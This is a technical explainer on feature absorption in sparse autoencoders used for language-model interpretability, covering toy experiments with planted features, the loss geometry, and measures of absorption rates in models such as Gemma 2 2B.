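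The paper's text gives k = 2, but the caption of the figure with this result gives 12. A budget of 12 would never bind if the SAE had one latent per feature, and under this argument, absorption would then bring no reward. The smaller value fits Chanin and colleagues' explanation that absorption improves reconstruction at a given k.

Under ordinary TopK, each input has its own two slots. At the same rates, the expected squared error is about 0.62 for the separate code and 0.42 for the absorbed code. The absorbed code's advantage is a little larger than with BatchTopK, but it is no longer exact because some inputs contain three or more of the other features.

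### Why a tight budget also rewards small steps

When a fixed budget excludes latents that would otherwise fire, the loss has a slope at the separate code, as it does under L1, even though the budget counts latents as an L0 penalty does. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove this for SAEs whose encoder and decoder share the same directions. On an input where two features are active, the first feature's latent may fire while the budget excludes the second's. Tilting the first latent's direction towards the second feature by a small amount ε then recovers some of the missing part. If both features have strength 1, the squared error on that input falls by about 2ε. On inputs where the tilt does harm, the error rises only in proportion to ε². For small enough ε the reduction outweighs the increase, so the correct dictionary is not a local minimum.

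For a nested pair, this applies in both directions. Tilting the child's latent towards p helps when the parent's latent is left inactive, and tilting the parent's latent towards c helps when the child's is. Inputs that contain the parent without the child limit only the parent's latent's tilt, as they do when shrinkage causes the tilts under L1.

The features in one example from the same paper form a nested pair, though Chanin and Garriga-Alonso don't present them as one. The parent appears alone in 40 per cent of inputs and with the child in another 40 per cent, and the child never appears alone. The SAE has two latents, but only one can be active per input. With the correct directions, the expected squared error is 0.4. Keeping the child's latent at c and mixing some of c into the parent's latent reduces this to 0.154. The absorbed dictionary reduces it to zero, because it has one latent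 along p, which matches the parent alone, and one along the joint direction, which matches the pair.

A tight budget also causes latents to mix features when no feature is nested inside another. In one experiment, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso planted five features, with two active on average and one correlated with each of the other four. An SAE with an average budget of 2 recovered all five. With a budget of 1.8, an SAE that started from the correct directions moved away from them, and the other four latents each took on part of the correlated feature. When the correlation was negative, they took on a negative amount of it. On the 50 features with a true average of 11 active, a trained SAE with a budget of 5 had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary under the same budget.

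Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard this as a form of hedging caused by too few slots rather than too few latents. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) also lists both sparsity level and dictionary size as factors that affect merging. In an SAE trained on a language model, a child's latent could contain some of its parent because of either hedging or absorption. The more specific sign of absorption is that the parent's latent doesn't activate when the child concept is present.

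In the 12-feature example, a budget of 2.14 or more would remove the reward for absorption, because both codes would be exact. A penalty has no such cutoff when strengths are fixed, since any positive λ favours the absorbed code. But a budget can also be too large. With a budget of 18 on the 50 features, the SAE again mixed features together, although many latents were still correct. Lowering the budget from 20 to 11 during training gave the right features, while raising it from 2 to 11 left many wrong ones in place.

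Nobody knows the true number of active features per token in a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate about 200 active latents per token for SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, based on how much the decoder directions overlap and how well small sets of latents classify text. Many public SAEs use fewer than 100. If the estimate is roughly right, common budgets are tight enough to reward absorption.

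### A threshold for a whole family

In *HiPACE*, Zhang also compares codes under an L0 penalty, but uses "absorption" to mean the collapse of a whole family onto its shared direction. Each child in the planted data is v + αr, where v is the direction common to the family, r is a direction unique to that child, and α sets how distinctive the children are. All these directions are orthogonal unit vectors. When k children are active together (k here is a number of features, not a budget), their vectors add, so the input is kv plus α times the sum of their unique directions.

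Zhang compares two ways to encode it. One latent per active child gives an exact reconstruction and costs λk. A single latent along v recovers the shared part but loses the k distinctive parts, for a total of α²k + λ. The single latent is at least as cheap when λ(k − 1) ≥ α²k, or

λ ≥ α²k / (k − 1).

Suppose three children are active and α² = 0.25. The threshold is 0.25 × 3/2 = 0.375. The table shows the total cost on either side of it, along with a third code that has separate latents for the shared direction and for each distinctive part:

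| Latents in use | Active | Squared error | Cost at λ = 0.3 | Cost at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared direction, plus each distinctive part | 4 | 0 | 1.20 | 2.00 |
| One per child, each including the shared direction | 3 | 0 | 0.90 | 1.50 |
| Shared direction only | 1 | 0.75 | 1.05 | 1.25 |

The first row is the separate code, the second is absorption in the sense of Chanin and colleagues, and the third is absorption in Zhang's sense. In the second row, every child's latent carries the parent direction and no parent latent fires. This code always uses one fewer latent than the separate code, so it beats the separate code at every positive λ. A penalty below Zhang's threshold therefore doesn't protect against a silent parent latent.

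The silent-parent fault can appear without an L1 term, as it does in both the L0 count at the start of this section and the BatchTopK experiment. Zhang acknowledges that the theorem doesn't cover this fault, and instead attributes it to the dynamics of L1 training, which can't explain these two cases.

The formula predicted the changeover well on planted data. Zhang tried 30 combinations of family size and α², drew 20,000 inputs for each, and found the λ at which the single latent began to have the lower loss on at least half of the inputs with two or more active children. The formula, applied to the most common number of active children, predicted this λ to within 5.3 per cent in every case. This is a narrow test, since it compares the same two loss formulas on random inputs without training any SAEs. Zhang also trained TopK SAEs for 16 combinations. In 12 of these, the changeover came within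 one slot of the prediction. The other four all had families of 16 children, and in those the SAEs kept a latent for the shared direction alongside latents for the distinctive parts.

The evidence from a language model is mixed. Zhang used public TopK SAEs for Pythia-160m, a small model from the research group EleutherAI, and built families of nouns from the lexical database WordNet. Zhang preregistered the prediction that families with a lower threshold would more often share one top latent, with a correlation of −0.6 or below. The measured correlation was +0.41. Zhang traced much of this result to family size, since members of a small family are more likely to share a latent by chance.

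The next measure Zhang developed was how closely the SAE's decoder directions match the family's shared direction, minus how closely they match the individual children. With family size held constant, it correlated negatively with the threshold, as predicted (−0.68 in layer 6 and −0.93 in layer 11). On new families not used to choose the measure, the correlations were −0.61 and −0.91, and groups of randomly chosen children did not reproduce them.

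These correlations are strong, but they test the theorem only indirectly. A TopK SAE has no λ, and the estimated threshold uses family size in place of the number of children active at once. With family size held constant, the threshold varies only with α², so the result mainly concerns how widely a family's members spread around their shared direction. Zhang also added family directions to the model's activations to see whether they affected its output. Adding the parent direction raised the model's preference for the parent category by a median of 0.0523 logits (the raw scores behind its word probabilities), and adding a child direction raised it by the same amount.

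## Training small autoencoders on planted features

The calculations show which code has the lower loss, but gradient descent may still end up with the other one. Chanin and colleagues therefore trained an SAE on four planted features, once with all four independent and once with one nested inside another. The experiment is easy to repeat:

1. Pick four directions of length 1, at right angles to one another, in a 50-dimensional space. Call them features 0 to 3.
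2. For each sample, switch on feature 0 with probability 0.25 and each of the others with probability 0.05. Add up the directions of the active features.
3. Train a ReLU SAE with four latents on 100 million samples, using an L1 coefficient of 0.00003 and a learning rate of 0.0003.
4. Compare each latent's encoder and decoder directions with the four features.
5. Do it again with one change: feature 1 can be active only when feature 0 is.

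Chanin and colleagues used SAELens, an open-source library for training SAEs. According to *Training SAEs on Synthetic Data*, Decode Research's guide to the library's tools for planted features, small models can train in under a minute on an ordinary CPU, though training on 100 million samples presumably takes longer. The tools are still in beta, so recording the library version is useful.

In the nested run, feature 1 is still active in 5 per cent of samples, and so in a fifth of the samples that contain feature 0, as in the running example. Each feature is equally common in both runs, so any difference in the result must come from the nesting. Features 2 and 3 stay independent throughout and act as a control.

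When the four features were independent, the SAE recovered each one in its own latent. When feature 1 fired only if feature 0 did, the SAE learned the absorbed code for that pair and still recovered features 2 and 3 perfectly.

With a unit-norm decoder, absorption lowers the average L1 by 0.029. At this experiment's coefficient, that reduces the loss by less than 0.000001, compared with an average squared input length of 0.4. Such a small difference can matter because the codes with and without absorption both reconstruct every input exactly, so their reconstruction loss is the same. But the penalty may not be the only cause of absorption. Early in training, before the parent's latent works properly, the reconstruction gradient pulls a latent that fires on p + c towards the whole vector, so that latent may start out near the joint direction. A run with the coefficient set to zero would help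 separate the two explanations.

### Reading the similarity tables

Researchers usually report such a run as two grids of cosine similarities, one for the encoder and one for the decoder. Each row is a latent and each column is a planted feature. The order of the latents is arbitrary (in the nested run, latent 2 represented feature 3 and latent 3 represented feature 2), so start by finding the feature that each row matches best. For a parent and child, perfect versions of the two codes would have these entries:

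| Code | Latent | Encoder, parent | Encoder, child | Decoder, parent | Decoder, child |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | Parent's | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Separate | Child's | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Absorbed | Parent's | 0.71 | −0.71 | 1 | 0 |
| Absorbed | Child's | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

In the separate code, the encoder and decoder grids are identical. With absorption, the parent's row in the encoder grid has a negative entry for the child, and the child's row in the decoder grid has a positive entry for the parent.

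The decoder entries are more informative about absorption than the encoder entries. To rebuild p and p + c with one latent each, the decoder directions have to be p and p + c. The encoder is less constrained, because the parent's latent only needs an activation of 1 on p and a result of zero or less on p + c. The encoder direction p − 2c therefore works as well as p − c, and its cosines with p and c are 0.45 and −0.89. A negative entry in the parent's encoder row is informative, but its exact size is a poor measure of the degree of absorption.

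Chanin and colleagues suggest looking for this mismatch between encoder and decoder in SAEs trained on language models, where there are no planted features to compare with. They caution that the encoder and decoder can differ for other reasons. Making them share their directions is a possible remedy, since the SAE then can't represent the absorbed code in this form.

### What the activations add

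Activations provide a second check. If the child's latent has absorbed the parent and its decoder has unit norm, it should activate at √2, or about 1.414, on p + c. In one run of the nested experiment, the child's latent activated at 1.42 on that input and the parent's latent at 0. On the parent alone, the parent's latent activated at 0.99.

The match with √2 also indicates that the decoder directions had length 1. Shrinkage doesn't explain the remaining error of less than half a per cent, because it would make the activation too small, and by only 0.000015 at this coefficient.

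The same reasoning works for partly absorbed codes. When both features have strength 1, the child latent's activation should be √(1 + δ²) and the parent latent's should be 1 − δ. We can therefore calculate δ from the child latent's activation and check whether the parent latent's activation matches 1 − δ.

### Why nesting leaves the child's direction open

The family of codes indexed by δ shows that absorption is possible. A picture of the same codes makes it clearer why it doesn't happen with independent features.

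In the plane that contains p and c, p lies at 0° and c at 90°. Activations can't be negative, so two latents can exactly rebuild only inputs in the wedge between their decoder directions. An SAE with two latents for the pair therefore has zero error only if all the inputs lie inside that wedge.

When the features are independent, there are inputs at 0° (parent alone), 45° (both) and 90° (child alone), so the wedge between the two decoder directions must cover 0° to 90°. A wider wedge would require larger activations for every input, so the L1 penalty favors decoder directions exactly along p and c. Inputs with the child alone fix the child's direction. In the independent run, 3.75 per cent of samples contain feature 1 without feature 0, or about 3.75 million samples over all of training.

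Nesting removes these samples. The remaining inputs lie at 0° and 45°, and they fit in any wedge that runs from p to an angle φ of 45° or more. To rebuild p + c, the child's latent needs an activation of 1/sin φ and the parent's latent needs 1 − cot φ. The total simplifies to

1 + tan(φ/2).

| Angle of the child's decoder direction | L1 on an input with both features |
|---|---|
| 90° (child direction) | 2.00 |
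| 75° | 1.77 |
| 60° | 1.58 |
| 45° (joint direction) | 1.41 |

Narrowing the wedge between the two decoder directions lowers the sparsity penalty without worsening reconstruction, until the angle φ between them reaches 45°. Below 45°, p + c falls outside the wedge. The lowest-loss code therefore has its decoder directions along the two edges of the data. When the child occurs only with the parent, one of these edges is the joint direction, p + c.

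The argument assumes the SAE has as many latents as features. Too few latents cause a different kind of mixing, and extra latents cause a problem even when the features are independent.

The same issue arises in non-negative matrix factorisation, which explains data as sums of a few components with non-negative weights. Barbarino, Gillis and Saha (2025), in *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition*, point out that there are typically infinitely many exact solutions, because one can usually enlarge the region that the components enclose. A common remedy is to choose the solution with the smallest volume, which recovers the true components if the data are spread out enough. The strongest version of this requirement, separability, is that every component appears by itself somewhere in the data. In a satellite image, each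 material would need a pixel that shows only that material. Weaker conditions are enough for three or more components, but with two, both have to appear alone, and a nested child never does. In the two-feature case, minimising volume and applying an L1 penalty both select the narrowest wedge that fits the data, although the L1 penalty doesn't measure volume.

Reconstruction error alone determines even less about which features an autoencoder learns. In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) give an example with four planted features in which the reconstruction loss is almost zero although the learned directions match none of them. They also prove that if an encoder can have one latent for each parent concept that responds to all its subconcepts, then another encoder can move one of those subconcepts to its own latent.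 For example, a "dog" latent could fire on golden retrievers, huskies and German shepherds but not on border collies. The theorem shows that an encoder can have such a gap, but we still need the sparsity argument to show that training favors it.

### A general test for stable pairs

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives a condition that any optimal dictionary must satisfy under an L1 penalty with non-negative activations and unit-norm decoder directions, whatever process generated the data. For two latents A and B, the condition uses B's activations on all inputs where A is off. Each activation is rescaled by subtracting B's overall average and dividing by that average, so that zero becomes −1. The negative cosine between the two decoder directions must lie within the range of these rescaled activations, assuming B is sometimes off. If it doesn't, some small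 change to the activations and directions lowers the loss.

In the separate code for a nested pair, let A be the parent's latent and B the child's. Whenever A is off, B is also off, and the range is the single value −1. The condition then requires a cosine of 1, so both latents must have the same direction. But p and c are at right angles, with a cosine of 0, so the separate code does not meet it.

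The absorbed code passes the test. When the parent's latent is off, the child's latent is sometimes off and sometimes at 1.41. Its average activation in the running example is 0.071, so its rescaled values run from −1 to 19. This range contains −0.71, the negative of the cosine between p and the joint direction. With the latents' roles swapped, the range is −1 to 4, which also contains −0.71.

Absorption turns the hierarchy into what Dorrell calls "mutually exclusive features", since no input activates both latents. Dorrell also finds that a set of features remains stable if each feature appears alone in at least one data point and is absent at least half the time, which agrees with the wedge picture.

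Passing the test doesn't guarantee that a dictionary is optimal, and the derivation leaves out the encoder. Still, when Dorrell trained two-latent dictionaries on data with different kinds of correlation, substantial mixing occurred only where the condition failed. In an L1 SAE trained on GPT-2 small, none of the roughly 14 million pairs formed by 3,700 of the more active latents violated the condition on text like the training data, so no latent in this group fired only when another one did. Violations appeared when the same SAE processed French or German Wikipedia or computer code, and they tended to be hierarchical. On French text, for example, a latent for French loan words was active whenever a certain grammatical latent was. These results are what we'd expect if training removes nested pairs of latents, although the test doesn't measure how many nested concepts the language model itself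 contains.

### A parent whose strength varies

If the parent's strength varies, the inputs with both features no longer all point in the same direction. An input ap + c lies above 45° when a is less than 1 and below 45° when a is more than 1. The wedge has to reach, or nearly reach, the steepest of these inputs, so it can't narrow as far as before.

This limit accounts for the weak parent activations that Chanin and colleagues found when they varied the parent's strength. In that run, the child's latent had an activation of about 1.27, which implies a δ of about 0.78 and lets us predict what the parent's latent should do:

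| Parent's strength | Child's latent | Parent's latent | Predicted for parent's latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.27 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 0.90 | 1.27 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 0.75 | 1.26 | 0.00 | 0 |

The prediction in each row is the parent's strength minus 0.78, or 0 if that is negative. At a strength of 0.75, the prediction is therefore 0, and the output contains slightly too much of the parent. When both features have strength 1, the activations add up to 1.49, which is much closer to the fully absorbed code's total of 1.41 than to the separate code's total of 2.

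This partial absorption is not much better than full absorption for someone using the parent's latent as a detector. The latent activates at 1.00 when the parent is present at strength 1 without the child, so a detector with its threshold at half that value would miss all three of these inputs.

In another run of this variant, the parent's latent was more active than expected. On an input with both features at strength 1, the child's latent had an activation of 1.37, which implies a δ of 0.94 and an activation of 0.06 for the parent's latent, but the actual value was 0.20. On the parent alone, the parent's latent had an activation of 1.14 instead of 1. A constant decoder offset of about −0.14 along p would explain both discrepancies, because the parent's latent would have to be 0.14 more active to cancel it. The SAE was therefore closer to full absorption than the activation of 0.20 suggests.

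Anyone repeating the experiment should also check the spread of the parent's strength. Chanin and colleagues give a variance of 0.1 (a standard deviation of about 0.32), while the other run used a standard deviation of 0.1 (a variance of 0.01).

### A child that sometimes appears alone

Now suppose the child occasionally appears without its parent, with probability p₀₁. These inputs lie at 90°, outside a wedge that has narrowed. When λ is small, the earlier formula for loosely nested features reduces to

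δ ≈ λp₁₁ / (2p₀₁),

so a larger penalty should cause more absorption, and more frequent appearances of the child alone should cause less.

In the experiments, the child appeared with its parent 95 per cent of the time and alone the other 5 per cent. Chanin and colleagues report one such run. Two others used coefficients of 0.005 and 0.02, both far larger than the 0.00003 of the basic experiment. The last column is calculated from the child's activation on inputs with both features:

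| Run | Child alone: child's latent | Both: child's latent | Both: parent's latent | Implied δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chanin and colleagues | 0.95 | 1.05 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Coefficient 0.005 | 0.93 | 1.07 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| Coefficient 0.02 | 0.70 | 1.40 | 0.00 | 0.98 |

With the larger coefficient, the parent's latent did not activate at all when the child was present, even though the child sometimes appeared alone. The direction of the effect matches the estimate, but the size doesn't. At these rates, the estimated δ is about 0.05 for a coefficient of 0.005 and 0.19 for 0.02.

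At 0.02, the SAE may have settled on a suboptimal code. Compared with the separate code, full absorption lowers the loss by about 0.012 on each input with both features, but adds about 0.5 to the squared error on each input with the child alone. There are 19 of the former for each of the latter, so absorption removes roughly 0.22 of loss for every 0.5 it adds, and the separate code should have a clearly lower loss overall. But once the parent's latent stops firing on inputs with the child, those inputs contribute no gradient to its encoder, so training has no direct way to make it fire on them again.

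This can't explain the result at 0.005, where both latents still fire. The planted rates may also have differed slightly from what the description suggests. If the child had appeared alone in about 1 of every 180 appearances instead of 1 in 20, the lowest-loss codes would be close to the trained ones at both coefficients. Either way, the formula is useful only for predicting which changes strengthen or weaken absorption.

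In the run with a coefficient of 0.02, the encoder direction of the child's latent contained some of the parent, which the experimenters called strange and couldn't explain. The activations explain it, because the best activation for a partly absorbed latent depends on whether the parent is present. On p + c, the best activation is √(1 + δ²). On c alone, it is 1/√(1 + δ²), the length of c's projection onto the latent's decoder direction. The product of the two should be 1, and in the table it is between 0.98 and 1.00. To produce the larger activation when the parent is present, the encoder has to respond to the parent. A negative bias can then keep the latent inactive when the parent appears without the child.

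### Features that overlap

The features so far have been at right angles, but a language model's features overlap. Another variant therefore had ten features in nine dimensions, as close to right angles as possible, so each pair had a cosine of about 0.1 or −0.1. Feature 0 was active in 25 per cent of samples and each of the others in 5 per cent. Feature 1 was again active only when feature 0 was. The L1 coefficient was 0.03, since the smaller value didn't seem to be enough with this much overlap.

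The SAE still absorbed the parent. The calculation changes little, because the vector p + c has length 1.48 if the cosine between parent and child is 0.1 and 1.34 if it is −0.1. Both are less than 2, so a single latent can replace two activations of 1 with a lower L1 penalty.

The encoder of the parent's latent also barely responded to features 2 to 9. Overlap may help absorption. With ten evenly spread features in nine dimensions, no encoder direction can respond to the parent without also responding to at least one other feature. The separate code therefore has some interference, unless a bias filters it out. If the encoder has to avoid responding only to features 2 to 9, one direction is available. When the cosine between parent and child is negative, that direction responds to them with equal strength and opposite sign, as p − c does in the absorbed code. Absorption loses this advantage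 when the cosine is positive, because the direction then responds to both with the same sign.

### Spare latents and combinations

An SAE with more latents than features can go wrong even when the features aren't nested. The blog post *Broken Latents*, a follow-up by members of the same group, describes an SAE with eight latents trained on four independent features. The features were at right angles in 20 dimensions, and each was active in 20 per cent of samples with strength 1. Ideally, four latents would represent the features and the other four would never fire.

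Only two of the spare latents stopped firing. Of the others, one duplicated a correct latent, and another represented features 0 and 1 together. When both features were present, this combination latent fired and the latents for the individual features did not. Each individual latent therefore had a gap in its recall, much as a parent's latent does, although neither feature implied the other.

Till had predicted such latents, and *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* studied the same tendency in a model with two hidden dimensions. For example, each object in a set might have one of three colors and one of three shapes. Six latents can represent the colors and shapes separately, with two active for each object. An SAE with nine latents could instead have one for each combination, such as "blue square", and activate only one per object.

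In the wedge picture, a spare latent can go in the middle while the other two stay on the edges. In the eight-latent experiment, each pair of features appears together in 4 per cent of samples, so a latent for one pair lowers the average L1 by up to 0.023, slightly less than the 0.029 that absorption saves in the running example.

By Dorrell's test, in the notation used here, adding a latent can lower the loss if the reconstruction error on any input is longer than λ/2. Shrinkage makes each activation λ/2 too small, so an input rebuilt by a single aligned latent has an error of exactly λ/2, which does not exceed the threshold. An input rebuilt by two latents at right angles has two such errors, with a combined length of about 0.71λ. In the separate code, a new latent can therefore lower the loss whenever any two features appear together.

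By this measure, the eight-latent SAE didn't find the best code either. Features 2 and 3 also appeared together in 4 per cent of samples, and giving that pair one of the two unused latents would have lowered the penalty. But a latent that never fires receives no gradient from the loss, so ordinary training can't put it to use.

Spare latents do no harm if features never appear together. Dorrell trained a dictionary with 30 latents on points that each lay on one of the four arms of a cross, and only four latents ever fired. The number of latents an SAE can use depends on the number of distinct directions in its inputs, and features that combine freely produce many more directions than there are features.

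*Broken Latents* considers an SAE for a large language model unlikely to have more latents than the model has features, though this could happen with smaller models, such as those that play games. But an SAE can learn a combination of features even without spare latents, because a common combination can displace a rare feature, as in Till's example.

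## Measuring absorption in language models

The true features of a language model are unknown, so a test for absorption needs a concept that people can label reliably and that the model clearly represents. Chanin and colleagues chose the first letter of a word, because anyone can check whether a token starts with S, and each word that does is a natural child of the concept "starts with S".

They trained a linear probe as a stand-in for the parent direction. A linear probe is a classifier that gives a yes or no answer based on a single direction in the activation vector. It learns from labelled examples with no sparsity term, so training doesn't reward it for missing the first letter of "short". Each prompt listed a few words with their first letters and ended with a new word, whose first letter Gemma 2 2B had to name. They took the activation vector at the new word's token, trained the probes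 on 80 per cent of the tokens and tested them on the rest.

They then looked for the latent that best matched each probe. No SAE in Gemma Scope equalled the probes' F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect detector. The latents in sparse SAEs tended to have high precision and low recall, and those in denser SAEs the reverse. Low recall alone doesn't establish absorption, so they also examined individual tokens.

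### The latent for "short"

In a layer 3 SAE with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, latent 6510 looks like a detector for "starts with S", with an F1 of 0.81. It does not fire on "short", although the probe classifies that token correctly and the model can spell it. Latent 1085, which responds to "short" and variants such as "SHORT", fires instead.

If this is absorption, latent 1085 should also add the S direction to the output. Its decoder direction has a cosine of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But its activation is about five times as large, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction.

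To test whether the model uses that component, Chanin and colleagues set one latent's activation to zero (an ablation) and measured how much this changed the model's answer, scored as the logit of the correct letter minus the average logit of the other 25. They also added the SAE's reconstruction error back in, so that inserting the SAE did not itself change the answer. On "short", ablating latent 1085 had an effect of more than 6, while every other latent's effect was well below 0.5. When they removed the probe direction from latent 1085 and repeated the ablation, the effect vanished. The model therefore used the S component of latent 1085 to identify the first letter of "short".

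A small cosine doesn't imply a weak incentive to absorb. The cosine here is 0.12, compared with 0.71 for a fully absorbed planted pair, but the planted features had equal strengths. If the probe direction is roughly the parent direction, a cosine of 0.12 means that the rest of latent 1085's output is about 8.3 times as strong as the S part. With strengths of 1 and 8.3, the L1 penalty is about 9.3 for the separate code and 8.3 for the absorbed code. Absorption lowers the penalty by 0.94, nearly the whole activation of the parent's latent, compared with 0.59 when the strengths are equal.

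### From one token to a rate

Chanin and colleagues turned this case study into a measure, the absorption rate:

1. Train a probe for each letter.
2. Find the letter's main latents. Start with the best one, and add another only if it raises the F1 of a classifier built on these latents by more than 0.03. This step allows for harmless splits, such as separate latents for "l" and "L".
3. Collect the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which all the main latents are silent. If a letter has more than 200, sample 200 of them.
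4. On each of these tokens, estimate the ablation effect of every latent.
5. Count the token as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeds the runner-up's by at least 1.0.
6. Divide the number of absorbed tokens by the number of tokens with that letter that the probe classifies correctly.

They set the thresholds by inspecting examples and report that a range of values works about equally well, such as 0.5 to 3.0 for the lead in step 5. The cosine threshold is very lenient. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 2,304-dimensional activation vectors, about one random direction in nine would have a cosine above 0.025 with the probe. The threshold is meant to rule out obvious non-candidates with little computation, and the evidence for absorption comes from the ablation.

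The measure also works only in earlier layers because it relies on ablation. By about layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B, attention has copied the first letter from the word's token to the final token of the prompt, where the model predicts its answer. Ablating a latent at the word's token then has little effect, whether or not the SAE has absorbed the letter. The published rates therefore cover only layers 0 to 17.

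The rate also misses two kinds of absorption. If two latents share the parent direction, neither may have a large enough lead. If the main latent still fires faintly, as in the planted runs with a parent of varying strength, the token does not pass step 3. For these reasons, Chanin and colleagues think the rate is probably an underestimate.

### Results by width and sparsity

"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every SAE tested. In Gemma Scope, absorption was more common in wider and sparser SAEs, varied greatly between letters and showed no clear pattern across layers. It also appeared in the paper's own L1 SAEs for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and in TopK SAEs for the Llama model.

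Zhang and colleagues compared 36 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, 18 TopK and 18 ReLU, using a later version of the measure that needs no ablation. In TopK SAEs with about 65,000 latents, the average absorption rate was 22 to 32 per cent at an L0 of 20 to 40. No TopK SAE with an L0 of 160 or more exceeded 2.4 per cent. These results fit the calculation for fixed budgets, in which absorption improves reconstruction only while the budget is too small for all the active features.

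A low rate does not guarantee a good detector, though. These figures are for four of the TopK SAEs:

| Latents | L0 | Tokens absorbed | Precision of parent's latent | F1 of parent's latent | Parent's latent fires when a child's does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 40 | 4% | 0.58 | 0.68 | 65% |
| 65,000 | 40 | 41% | 0.80 | 0.39 | 41% |
| 65,000 | 160 | 3% | 0.42 | 0.55 | 91% |
| 65,000 | 640 | 0% | 0.16 | 0.19 | 99% |

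(The absorption column pools all tokens, so common letters count for more than in the averages above.)

At an L0 of 640, absorption is gone, but only because the latents fire so broadly that they miss few tokens. A typical letter latent now fires on at least half of the tokens of each of about nine different letters.

The absorption rate can also be low because no other latent takes over the letter when the main latent misses it. This happened in ReLU SAEs with an L0 below about 50, where the main latents fired on as little as 9 per cent of a letter's tokens. Across all 36 SAEs, the plain miss rate had a correlation of only 0.15 with the absorption rate. When Zhang and colleagues counted only the misses on which another latent associated with the letter fired, the correlation was 0.95. An absorption rate is therefore hard to interpret without the latent's precision and recall.

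### Replacing ablation with projection

The later version measures how much each latent contributes to the reconstruction along the probe direction. Chanin and colleagues proposed it in an appendix, and *SAEBench* (2025), a standard set of tests for SAEs, adopted it. Let d be the unit-length probe direction. A latent with activation f and decoder direction w contributes f(w·d). Dividing this by a·d, where a is the model's activation vector, gives the latent's share of the letter's signal. *AbsTopK* (2025) reports that the benchmark requires an absorbing latent to have a share of at least 0.4 and a cosine of at least 0.025 with the probe.

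The score for a token is then

A / (A + M),

where A is the total contribution of the absorbing latents and M is that of the main latents. Several latents can absorb together, and the main latents may still fire. As *Feature Hedging* (2025) notes, this catches partial absorption.

In the two-feature model, this score is equal to the absorption fraction δ. On p + c, the child's latent contributes δ along the parent direction and the parent's latent contributes 1 − δ, so the score is δ / (δ + 1 − δ) = δ. The benchmark averages over all tokens that the probe classifies correctly. In the running example, the child is present in only a fifth of the inputs that contain the parent, so even full absorption gives an average of 0.2:

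| δ | Average with partial absorption counted | Average with only a silent parent counted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.32 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.78 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The second row is zero because 0.32 is below the minimum share of 0.4. The third row uses the δ from the planted run in which the parent's strength varied, and whether any absorption shows up there depends on which score is used. An average of 0.1 could mean that an SAE has fully absorbed half of the children or that it has half absorbed all of them.

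Published scores also differ in their details. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports two scores. The mean score allows up to three absorbing latents, each with a cosine of at least 0.1. The full score requires the main latents to be off and a single latent to supply at least 40 per cent of the signal, with a cosine of at least 0.025. The paper also extends the test from letters to families of concepts. *SAEBench* presents 1 minus the absorption score, so a higher number means less absorption.

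Projection is fast and works in every layer, but it shows only that a latent writes along a direction from which a probe can read the letter. Showing that the model uses that direction requires an intervention such as ablation.

### Searching without labels

Both versions need a labelled concept. Labels are hard to get for something like deception, and anyone with enough of them to train a good probe could use the probe as the detector. Finding absorption from the SAE alone would be more useful.

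Absorption in planted data produces a mismatch between a latent's encoder and decoder, but if the child is much stronger than the parent, the mismatch is so small that absorbed latents would be hard to distinguish from ordinary ones. In a fully absorbed pair with equal strengths, each latent's encoder and decoder directions have a cosine of 0.71. The cosine for "short" suggests that the child is 8.3 times as strong as the parent. At that ratio, the parent's encoder has to subtract only 0.12 of the child direction to stay inactive, since 1 − 0.12 × 8.3 is about zero, and the cosine between encoder and decoder is 0.99 for both latents.

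The mismatch could still add up in the parent's latent. Zhang and colleagues found about 79 absorbing latents per letter in the TopK SAE with 65,000 latents and an L0 of 40. With that many such children at right angles to one another, the parent's encoder and decoder would have a cosine of about 0.68. A cosine this low might identify a parent latent that fails to fire on many children, but each child's latent would still look normal. Zhang found a median cosine of 0.94 between encoder and decoder for the leading latents of noun families in Pythia-160m, and took this as evidence against hedging. Such a high cosine would not rule out absorption by strong children.

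In TopK SAEs, absorption may not be visible in the encoder at all. Zhang and colleagues looked at tokens on which a child's latent fired and the parent's did not. With k = 20, the parent's encoder still gave a positive value on 85 to 96 per cent of these tokens, but the parent's latent did not fire because 20 other latents had larger values. The parent's latent can therefore stay off without its encoder subtracting the child direction.

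Firing patterns are another possible clue. An absorbed parent and child never fire together, but both write the parent direction, so they should share some downstream effects. But a harmless split fits the same description. For example, latents for "l" and "L" never fire on the same first letter, and both indicate that the word starts with L.

Searching for nested latents is a poor way to find absorption, because absorption removes the overlap in firing that the search depends on. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, extracted 114,762 parent–child pairs from the firing patterns of one large SAE, including the chain "Food", "Potatoes", "Hash browns / rosti". In these pairs, the parent's latent fires with the child's, so the list would omit the pairs that absorption affects most.

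Zhang and colleagues came closest to measuring absorption without supervision, with a test that needs labels but no probe. It counts a token as absorbed if none of the letter's main latents fire but another latent does, and at least half of the tokens that latent fires on belong to the letter. Across the TopK SAEs, this count correlated at 0.975 with the probe-based rate. The correlation was 0.993 when they also chose the main latents without the probe, by comparing average activations on tokens that belong to the letter and tokens that don't.

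### Is an absorbed latent an error?

Latent 6510 does not activate on "short". This may not make the dictionary wrong, since the separate and absorbed codes can reconstruct the same vectors equally well.

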